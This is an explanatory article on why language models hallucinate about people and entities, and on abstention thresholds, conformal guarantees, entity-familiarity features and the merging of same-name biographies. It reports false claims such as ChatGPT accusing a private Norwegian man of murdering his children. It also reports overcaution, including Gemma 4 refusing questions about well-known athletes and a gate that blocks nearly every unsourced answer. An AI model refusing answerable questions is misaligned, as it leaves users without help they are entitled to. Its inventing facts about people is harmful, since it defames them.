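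A Norwegian case shows how much harm a wrong answer about a private person can do. In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The reply also included true details, such as his home town and the number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by the digital rights group noyb.

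In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the requirement in European data protection law that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb says ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and no longer repeats the story.

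Weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one would have required a very high threshold for the murder accusation in this story. If a false accusation does 999 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should make it only if it is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be true. A wrong home town might do no more harm than a right one does good, which would put the threshold at 0.5. A single score for the whole reply would combine these two claims, and the true details could raise it. A false answer also harms the person described, who may not be the user who would benefit from a right one. In this case they were the same man, but anyone could have asked the question.

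### Stating the costs in the prompt

Developers could state the penalties in the prompt and let the model apply the rule itself. Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests of language models, and Moon examined how well models comply. He tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The PopQA questions were drawn in equal numbers from each tenth of its popularity range. His prompt instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below t, and said that abstaining would earn a score of t.

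A model that follows the rule should abstain at least as often when t rises. On a subset of 500 questions, however, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" had a much larger effect than changing t. At t = 0.75, it raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points.

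Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with t. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means a model ignores the threshold and 1 means it follows the rule exactly. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher on this comparison, at 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still had little effect on their decisions about their own answers.

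Stronger models respond more to a stated threshold. According to Moon, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested, including the now older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its own answer was true. He used labelled examples to convert this judgment into a probability that the answer was right, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded t. Raising t therefore cannot increase the number of answers. The results below are averaged over the 12 model versions and use labelled examples from the same questions as the test.

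| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

The method did worse when the labelled examples came from a different collection than the test questions. With examples from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29 per cent of the PopQA questions and scored lower than if they had always abstained. With examples from PopQA, they abstained too often on TriviaQA, but at a threshold of 0.5 the method still scored better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. The likely reason for the difference is that PopQA includes many obscure subjects, on which the models are right less often at the same level of self-assessed confidence. If so, a threshold tuned on questions about well-known people will make a model answer too often about obscure ones.

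Thresholds sometimes transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* set thresholds on LongFact, a collection of prompts for long factual answers, and applied them to another such collection, FactScore. The error rates were worse than on LongFact but stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones, possibly because these two collections resemble each other more than TriviaQA and PopQA do.

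*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that a threshold can miss its target because the questions have changed or because the score itself is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Some scores seem to be more robust to a change of questions than others. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted token probabilities to predict how often a model's answers agree. On questions from a different area of mathematics, the adjusted scores were less well calibrated than the raw probabilities.

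### Separate thresholds for different questions

If base rates and the harm from errors vary, each type of question can have its own threshold, such as a low one for capital cities and a high one for living people. This requires enough labelled examples of each type and a reliable way to recognise the type. It also fails when the harm depends on the answer. "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" looks harmless, but a chatbot's reply to it contained a false accusation of murder. A safer system would also classify the claims in the draft answer, and require much more confidence to say that someone committed a crime than to name their home town.

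Separate thresholds may also bring little benefit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision-making systems built on language models, set one threshold on familiar data and another on data chosen to imitate a change in the inputs. Using the matching threshold for each input added little, because the second threshold was rarely stricter than the first. Using the stricter threshold for every input broke the error limit least often. The paper describes this as an after-the-fact finding that needs confirmation. It also recommends reporting coverage alongside violations, because a system that always abstains never breaks the limit.

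### Guarantees from conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. They use the usual threshold rule, in which *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) calls the threshold λ. In a simple version, we have n labelled questions, and W(λ) is the number that the model would answer wrongly with the threshold λ. To keep the probability of a wrong answer to the next question at or below α, we choose the lowest λ for which this value and all higher ones satisfy

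(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 5 per cent, the model may give at most 9 wrong answers, since (9 + 1) / 200 = 0.05.

If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions. If the model answers at most a share α of these wrongly, the probability that the new question is among those it gets wrong is at most α. We cannot check the new answer in advance, so we count it as wrong by adding 1 to the number of errors. A poor score makes the model abstain more often but does not weaken the guarantee.

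*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies this idea to language models. The method samples several answers and measures how well they agree, then sets the threshold so that the hallucination rate stays within a chosen limit while the model abstains as little as possible. It works with small calibration sets, which reduces the labelling people have to do by hand.

The simple version limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. A model that answers 10 per cent of questions and gets half of those answers wrong satisfies a limit of 5 per cent, although users cannot rely on its answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides separate guarantees for how often the model answers and how likely the answer is to be right. In the paper's experiments, 75 per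 cent of the answers given were correct. With a penalty of 3 for each mistake, a model with that accuracy would score the same on average as one that always abstains.

The guarantee also depends on the new questions coming from the same source as the labelled ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* notes that a shift between the two sets nullifies the guarantee. In the base-rate example, the linker produces false links for 0.5 per cent of all mentions in the commentaries, which meets a limit of 1 per cent. In the newspapers, the same linker at the same threshold produces them for 8.7 per cent.

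Even when the questions come from the same source, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average. An assistant could meet a 1 per cent limit while being wrong about most of the few private people in the sample. For this reason, *SHIFT-JEV* cites work recommending that developers recheck such guarantees for each deployment and enforce them for each group.

### A gate for answers with little support

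Another approach is an external gate that blocks an answer if there is too little support for it. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026), Hintsanen tests a gate that combines three scores between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority, P is how similar the answers stay when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in a supplied text. The gate computes a support deficit,

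S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

and blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. An answer therefore passes only if the three scores add up to at least 1.35.

The main test had 50 hand-written items, ten of each of five kinds. One kind could be answered from the supplied text. The other four involved missing answers, conflicting sources, related but unhelpful texts, and pressure to give a confident answer. The table shows how often three older OpenAI models answered when they should have abstained.

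| Model | No safeguard | Gate only | Instruction to abstain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 24% | 6% | 4% |

These figures give little support to Hintsanen's conclusion that the gate and the instruction work best together. The gate added nothing for the two stronger models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the difference between 6 and 4 per cent is a single item. But the gate never blocked any of the ten answerable items, whereas the instruction made the two stronger models abstain on one of them.

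The gate's main weakness was items with contradictory sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still answered 70 per cent of them, because they consistently chose one of the two sources and used its words, which kept all three scores high. The same could happen if a search returned pages about two different Peter Blackburns and the model always used the first.

In a second test, the models received 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, without any supplied text. Without a text, C is always 0, so A and P alone have to add up to 1.35, and the gate blocked between 98 and 100 per cent of the answers. Hintsanen counts every block as correct, because the test treats any answer without a source as a hallucination. But a model may know the answer from its training, and a chatbot that relied on this gate would abstain on nearly every question, including those it could answer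 correctly.

The threshold of 0.55 worked for questions with a supplied text but failed on questions without one. A lower threshold might help on questions without a text, but Hintsanen did not test one, and A and P would still be high whenever a model keeps giving the same wrong name. The combined system also needs about 22 model calls per question, which Hintsanen considers justified for medical, legal or financial questions but not for casual conversation.

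## Recognising a name compared with knowing facts about its bearer

A language model's confidence may be low because it doesn't recognise the name in the question, or because it recognises the name but lacks the fact the user wants. The confidence score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers looking for signs of recognition inside language models have found something like a linker's NIL. At least one model tends to decline by default, but a familiar name makes it more likely to answer. This can lead it to answer even when it lacks the requested fact.

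### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone by that name, and replied that it could not find a record of such a sports figure. When they had the same model continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". Guessing makes sense there, because in most documents a sport would come next. The model learned to decline during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

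According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), declining is the model's default, and a familiar name switches it off. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a particular concept, and traced how they strengthen or weaken one another. For a question about a person, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
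2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features also become active and suppress the features from steps 1 and 2.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" pushes the model towards naming a sport. It names one if this push is stronger than what remains of the "can't answer" features.

As a simplification, let d be the strength of the default, k the suppression caused by a familiar name and a the push towards some answer. The model then declines if

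d − k > a.

Bunescu and Paşca's linker similarly returned NIL unless the best candidate's score exceeded a fixed threshold, but it computed that score by comparing the candidate's entry with the text. In the language model, k and a can both be large even when the model lacks the right answer, as one of four examples shows.

| Name | Question | Effect of the name on the default | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
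| Michael Jordan | Which sport does he play? | Suppressed it | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin | Which sport does he play? | Did not suppress it | Declined |
| Josh Batson | Name one paper he wrote | Did not suppress it | Declined |
| Andrej Karpathy | Name one paper he wrote | Partly suppressed it | A famous paper by other people |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and the model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Batson is a less well-known researcher, and none of the "known answer" features were active for him.

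Anthropic attributes such errors to cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This explanation does not quite fit the Karpathy error, because the model chose a deep-learning paper and so evidently associated him with deep learning. It had some information about him but failed to produce one particular fact, like a model that can identify Bishop Peter Blackburn but cannot give his date of birth.

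To test their account, the researchers changed the strength of the features while the model was running. Activating the "known answer" features made the model invent a sport for Batkin, usually chess, and a paper for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to name a paper by Karpathy. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

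Other interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The successful interventions required feature strengths far above those in the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They left open whether the model has any deeper access to its own knowledge or only makes a plausible guess about it from the type of person in the question.

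### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in three smaller open models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They started with about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled each one known or unknown by testing whether a model could supply its attributes. They then examined the model's activations at the last token of each name, with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of fixed directions d_j, most of which get a weight of zero:

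x ≈ Σ a_j d_j + b.

Each weight a_j is a latent, which here plays the same role as a feature in the Anthropic study. The researchers wanted a latent that is active for unknown names and inactive for known ones. If f_j is the share of names for which latent j is active, its separation score is

s_j = f_j(unknown) − f_j(known).

A latent that was active for every unknown name and no known one would score 1. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types, so that it had to work for all of them. They found a latent for known names in the same way, with the sign reversed.

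In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent activates for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name latent activates for "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Misspelling a familiar name can also activate the unknown-name latent, as with "Michael Joordan".

The separation is far from perfect. For songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name latent was active on 53 per cent of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama. The known-name latent was active on 6, 22 and 13 per cent, respectively. Declining only when the unknown-name latent was active would have missed almost half of the new songs in the Gemma models, perhaps partly because some new songs reuse older titles.

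To find out whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat versions of the models, which means that they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations:

x_new = x + α d_j.

They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-name latent made it decline nearly all of them. Removing that latent's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Steering with the known-name latent had only a slight effect, although in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

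The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activations, and stronger steering did not always make the model more cautious. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, it declined to answer. At 500, which was within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player, although he comes from their collection of basketball players.

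The result in Llama was similar but less complete. Steering with the unknown-name latent made the model decline more often, including on questions about known entities, and removing that latent's direction made it decline less often. Steering with the known-name latent did not reduce how often it declined.

The latents also affected recall. Some of these models' attention heads copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced this attention in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, even for known names, but the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore decline too readily and also be less able to retrieve a fact it has encoded.

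Two other results suggest that recognising a name and knowing the answer need separate tests. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, so asking a model directly is not a reliable test of recognition. They also looked for latents that distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best one in an older Gemma model was most active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. Its AUROC was 0.732, better than chance but too low for a dependable check.

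### Whether models rely on these features

Steering shows that changing a feature can alter a model's behaviour, but not that the model uses the feature when nobody interferes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the main results for Gemma 2 2B and then tested whether the model uses the feature in this way. On 800 entities not used to choose the latents, the known-name latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name latent with 0.745. On questions about unknown entities, steering also worked, but only with values far outside the normal range.

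| Change to the unknown-name latent | Change in abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| Value that steering reaches, at the name only | +12.0 points |
| High but natural value, at the name only | +1.5 points |

Setting the latent to a natural value, near the 95th percentile of the values it takes without interference, had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Setting a separate direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect.

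Che and Li also swapped latent values within 148 pairs of questions, where one question was about a known entity and the other about an unknown one. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced only 12 per cent of this difference, and copying it the other way removed only 7 per cent. For the known-name latent, the figures were 5 and 20 per cent. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

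Another test used different names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name instead of a rare alias. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the known-name latent recovered none of it. The activations at the name therefore contain information that helps a model recall facts, but this latent does not carry it.

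Their results do not rule out a recognition mechanism spread over many features. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying its value from unknown to known entities reproduced 89 per cent of the difference in abstention, but copying it the other way removed only 7 per cent, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information or compensate for its loss. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 per cent. The original findings are best read as showing that models have information about whether a name is familiar, but that no single latent works as their NIL switch. Anthropic's researchers needed unusually strong interventions, which fits this reading.

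Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper contrast between detecting an unknown entity and declining to answer. They used 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A simple probe of Gemma 2 2B's activations separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on. But when they took the direction that distinguished the groups and added it to the activations, the model declined less often and made up more answers. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that produces refusals.

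The perfect separation probably overstates how well models detect unknown people. Many of the names sounded invented, and 83 per cent of the names could be classified correctly using only the length of the vector that represents a name before the model processes it. Galeone and colleagues answer that the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which spelling alone is less likely to explain.

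### Real and invented people

An invented journalist is harder to detect than an invented country, because almost any ordinary name could belong to someone. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested this with Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each group had 300 real entities, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity on Polish Wikipedia, and 60 invented ones. The invented names followed the rules of Polish, had about as many tokens as the real ones, and had no match in a search of Wikipedia.

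For each name, the models got a one-sentence question, such as "Who is …?". A probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of semantic entropy, which is computed from five sampled answers.

| Model | Real or invented: probe | Real or invented: semantic entropy | Right or wrong answer: probe | Right or wrong answer: semantic entropy |
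|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM, 12 billion | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.871 | 0.477 | – | – |

The probe was much better than semantic entropy at telling real entities from invented ones. Semantic entropy was more consistent at predicting whether an answer was right, though the differences between the two could be due to chance. Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real entities, so its figures for predicting correctness are especially uncertain. The table omits these figures for Gemma 4 because the judge counted most of its refusals as correct.

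Part of the probe's success may come from the form of the names, since a classifier given only their letters reached an AUROC of up to 0.786. Even a perfect probe for invented names would not be enough, because a model can recognise that someone is real without knowing anything useful about them. Brzezinka's earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), illustrates this with a measure of how concentrated the activations are. The measure can reveal that a model has never seen the invented name "Roman Lewandowicz", but not that the model is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he did not win.

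The models differed most in how they used their information about familiarity. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though a probe could distinguish most of the invented names from the real ones. Bielik's answers were right 68 per cent of the time for the most popular tenth of real entities and 6 per cent for the least popular tenth.

Gemma 4 declined in 62 per cent of its answers about invented entities and 44 per cent of those about real ones. The gap is small because its decisions depended heavily on the type of entity. It declined in 52 to 64 per cent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 per cent of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a general caution about biographies, in addition to any signal about what the model knows. Such caution may be reasonable, because false claims about people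 can do harm, but it makes "I don't know" a poor sign that the person is unfamiliar to the model. In a separate test, Gemma 4 declined to identify 24 per cent of well-known athletes.

Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 along a direction that separates familiar athletes from obscure and invented ones. Strong steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known athletes. Steering towards "familiar" reduced its refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Random directions of the same length garbled the text instead. Like Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, this shows that the direction can control refusals but doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide. The test had only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it.

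### Questions that take existence for granted

The question "Where did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival take place?" presupposes that the festival existed, while "Is there a festival called Melbourne Screams?" does not. In ordinary conversation, such a presupposition is good evidence, because people seldom ask where an event took place if it never happened. A model that has learned from such conversations may therefore treat the question itself as evidence that the festival existed.

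*PhantomBench* measured this effect with 62,411 invented items, of which about 36,900 were technical terms and 25,500 were entities. It formed the terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with blends, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It formed the entities by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". Human raters found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. A model may be more likely to interpret a name instead of declining when the name is vague.

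The study counts any reply that does not abstain as a hallucination, so for a question about existence, confirming that the thing exists counts as one. On average, the six models given the full test hallucinated about twice as often when asked what something was as when asked whether it existed, but their overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows results for a smaller set of invented entities, with a column for each type of question.

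| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
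| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, shows the largest effect. With reasoning set to low, it confirmed the existence of only 5 per cent of the entities but gave a place for 80 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about as often when asked whether a thing existed as when asked what it was, so asking it separately about existence would have helped little. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to invent a date than to confirm that the thing existed.

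The wording of the questions may explain some of these differences. A question about existence can be answered with "no", so a model that often says "no" will do well without recognising anything. Questions about a date or place have fewer plausible answers than questions about meaning, which could explain why models answered them less often in some cases.

Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly became rarer as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse than the 14-billion one on every type of question. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 also did worse than the 8-billion one on most types. Larger models have seen more names and can write more convincing accounts of those they have not seen, but the study did not test whether this explains the results.

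The reasoning models also had high hallucination rates on everything except existence. They differed from the other models in training too, so the comparison does not show that reasoning causes hallucinations. Within GPT-OSS, more reasoning reduced hallucinations. The figures exclude replies that exceeded the length limit before reaching an answer, which were common at higher reasoning settings. All 21 models in the study are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those.

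Specialist training had mixed effects on how often models hallucinated about invented terms in their own field. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for the general version. But a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated in 90 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the general version. Training on legal texts may have made the model better at explaining what a term could mean but no better at detecting that the term was new.

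### From invented things to rare ones

Most unknown entities in users' questions are real, so tests on invented ones are useful only if models treat the two alike. *PhantomBench* compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. The rates for invented entities correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real entities (at most 15 appearances in the Dolma collection), but at only 0.322 with those for common ones (at least 500 appearances).

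The higher correlation supports using invented things as a stand-in for rare ones. But it compares averages, not individual decisions. If one model abstains on 80 per cent of both groups and another on 20 per cent, the correlation will be high even if neither model can tell which names it knows. The comparison also left out people, about whom Gemma 4 was especially cautious.

Models that often abstained on invented things, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more often on common ones, but often for a different reason. With common things, models more often assumed the thing existed and said it had no particular date or place. A test that counts both responses as abstention does not distinguish "I don't know this festival" from "this concept has no location", which may be the correct answer for an abstract concept.

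A reply that abstains can also contain false information. *PhantomBench* examined 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of these, or 17 per cent of the 64, included something false or nonexistent. For example, a model might correctly decline to describe an invented festival and then recommend a similar one that does not exist either. A score that covers only the requested answer would not count these errors.

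Few comparable tests cover people. *PhantomBench* lists HalluLens, a hallucination test from 2025, among earlier studies that used artificial concepts, and notes that most of these studies cover few subjects or use names written by language models. Names written by one model may be easy or hard for other models to recognise as invented. Brzezinka's data set avoids this problem for people by following rules for Polish names, but it covers only one country and three professions.

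### Checking existence, recognition and the fact separately

The TAC contests treated linking a name and finding a person's attributes as separate tasks. Developers can also separate these steps in a language model by having it check three things in order.

The first check keeps a model from presupposing, when asked where a festival took place, that the festival exists. The model can first check whether it has any evidence of the festival. The festival may still exist if it has none, but the model can then report that it has no evidence, or search for some. A "yes" at this step is also only weak evidence that the festival exists, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29 per cent error rate shows.

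Recognition comes next, and means having some information about this particular person, place or organisation. A probe can estimate familiarity before the model writes anything, but it needs access to the activations. Users of a closed model could instead ask it to list facts about the person before asking for the one they need. This tests more than a yes-or-no question does, though the model may invent the list. Familiarity with the name is also not enough, since "Peter Blackburn" could be familiar because of the politician when the question is about someone else.

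The last check concerns the requested fact and needs its own score. Karpathy passes the first two checks but fails this one. Semantic entropy is a reasonable choice for the score because it was the most consistent predictor of wrong answers in Brzezinka's tests. However, it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

A single threshold on confidence merges all three. Let e be the probability that the thing exists, r the probability that the model has identified the right one if it exists, and f the probability that the fact is right if the first two conditions hold. The probability of a right answer is then

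p = e × r × f.

The values in the next table are invented.

| Question | e | r | f | p | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Melbourne Screams festival begin? | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | It knows of no such festival |
| Which paper did the journalist Peter Blackburn write for? | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | It has no reliable information about this journalist |
| When was Peter Blackburn, the bishop, born? | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Who he was, but not his birth year |

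With a threshold of 0.5, the model would answer "I don't know" to all three questions. It would be right to withhold the requested answer each time, but the user would not learn whether to check the name, say more about the person or look up a date. If the threshold is instead on familiarity alone, and is low enough to allow questions about Karpathy, the model may invent a paper for him. Raising it enough to block those questions will also make the model decline questions about obscure towns when it knows the requested fact.

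Each separate check will also sometimes stop a question that the model could have answered, and none of these studies tested all three together. If each check wrongly stopped 10 per cent of such questions, independently of the others, the model would lose 27 per cent of its right answers (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Developers could limit the loss by basing the decision to abstain only on the score for the fact itself, and using the first two checks to choose the wording of an abstention.

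## What to do when several entities fit the name or none does

A language model may be unsure of an answer about Peter Blackburn because it has information about several people of that name, or because it has none about anyone who fits. In the first case it can ask which one the user means, or answer for each of them. In the second case a clarifying question will rarely help, and the model should abstain or search.

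### Equal confidence, different replies

If r is a possible referent of the name in the question q, the probability that an answer a is right is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) P(a | q, r),

where the sum runs over all possible referents. Suppose a user asks which country Peter Blackburn came from, and the model considers the politician and the badminton player equally likely. If it is 90 per cent sure that the politician was British and that the player is Australian, "Britain" and "Australia" each get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A second user asks where the Brussels journalist came from. The model has no information about him but guesses from his surname that he was British, also with a confidence of 0.45.

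With a threshold of 0.75, the model would abstain both times. But if the first user explains that they mean the badminton player, the model's confidence in "Australia" rises to 0.9 and it can answer. Asking the second user whom they mean would not help, because they have already made that clear.

A single score for the answer cannot distinguish several good matches from none. A small margin between the two best candidates is not enough either, because two people who both fit badly can also have similar scores. It is better for the model to list the people the user might mean and then score an answer for each. Giving a separate answer for each person works well when there are two or three people and the facts are short. Asking the user which person they mean is better when there are many candidates or when confusing them could do harm.

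*mimeo* (2026) describes a program that checks whether an expert's name is ambiguous before turning that person's public writings and talks into instructions for AI agents. The check uses one web search and one call to a language model, and is meant to prevent the program from combining, for example, an economist with a basketball coach with the same name. If the name is ambiguous, the user picks a person, and if no user is present, the program stops.

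### Two lives in one biography

Shared names are common. *Who's Who* (2024) used Wikipedia and Wikidata to build 76,487 questions whose answers conflict because several entities have the same name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models sets of documents about different entities with the same name, such as several people called Michael Jordan. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged the entities.

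An answer that merges entities with the same name can be wrong even if every statement in it is true of one of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man from American football. Llama 2 wrote a biography of a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936, like the swimmer, and died in 1970, like the other man.

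Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or things on Wikipedia, and had models write biographies from the five best-matching passages. A common measure, FActScore, checks each claim separately, so the Hanley biography scores 100 per cent. Their version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against a single person's page. The table shows what human annotators found in 100 biographies per model.

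| Model | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the right person | Separate biographies per text | People per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, while Llama 2 nearly always wrote just one, often mixing facts about two people. Llama 2 scored higher than Tulu 2 on the usual measure only because it copied more sentences from the passages. A larger Llama 2 scored only slightly higher than the smaller one on an automatic version of D-FActScore (86.4 against 86.0 per cent). All these models are from 2023, and newer ones may merge people less often.

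A user also can't assume that the model has picked the most famous person. When a generated text covered only one of the several people in the passages, that person's Wikipedia page was the most viewed of the group in only 45 to 55 per cent of cases.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of a shared name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?" Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when asked to answer them, they nearly always did. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in at most about 5 per cent of their replies to ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were given retrieved passages.

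The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to say "ambiguous". The prompt told them to answer, which discourages questions. Shared names are also a minority of the cases. In earlier work that Chiang and Lee cite, ambiguous entities accounted for about 23 per cent of the questions in a similar data set.

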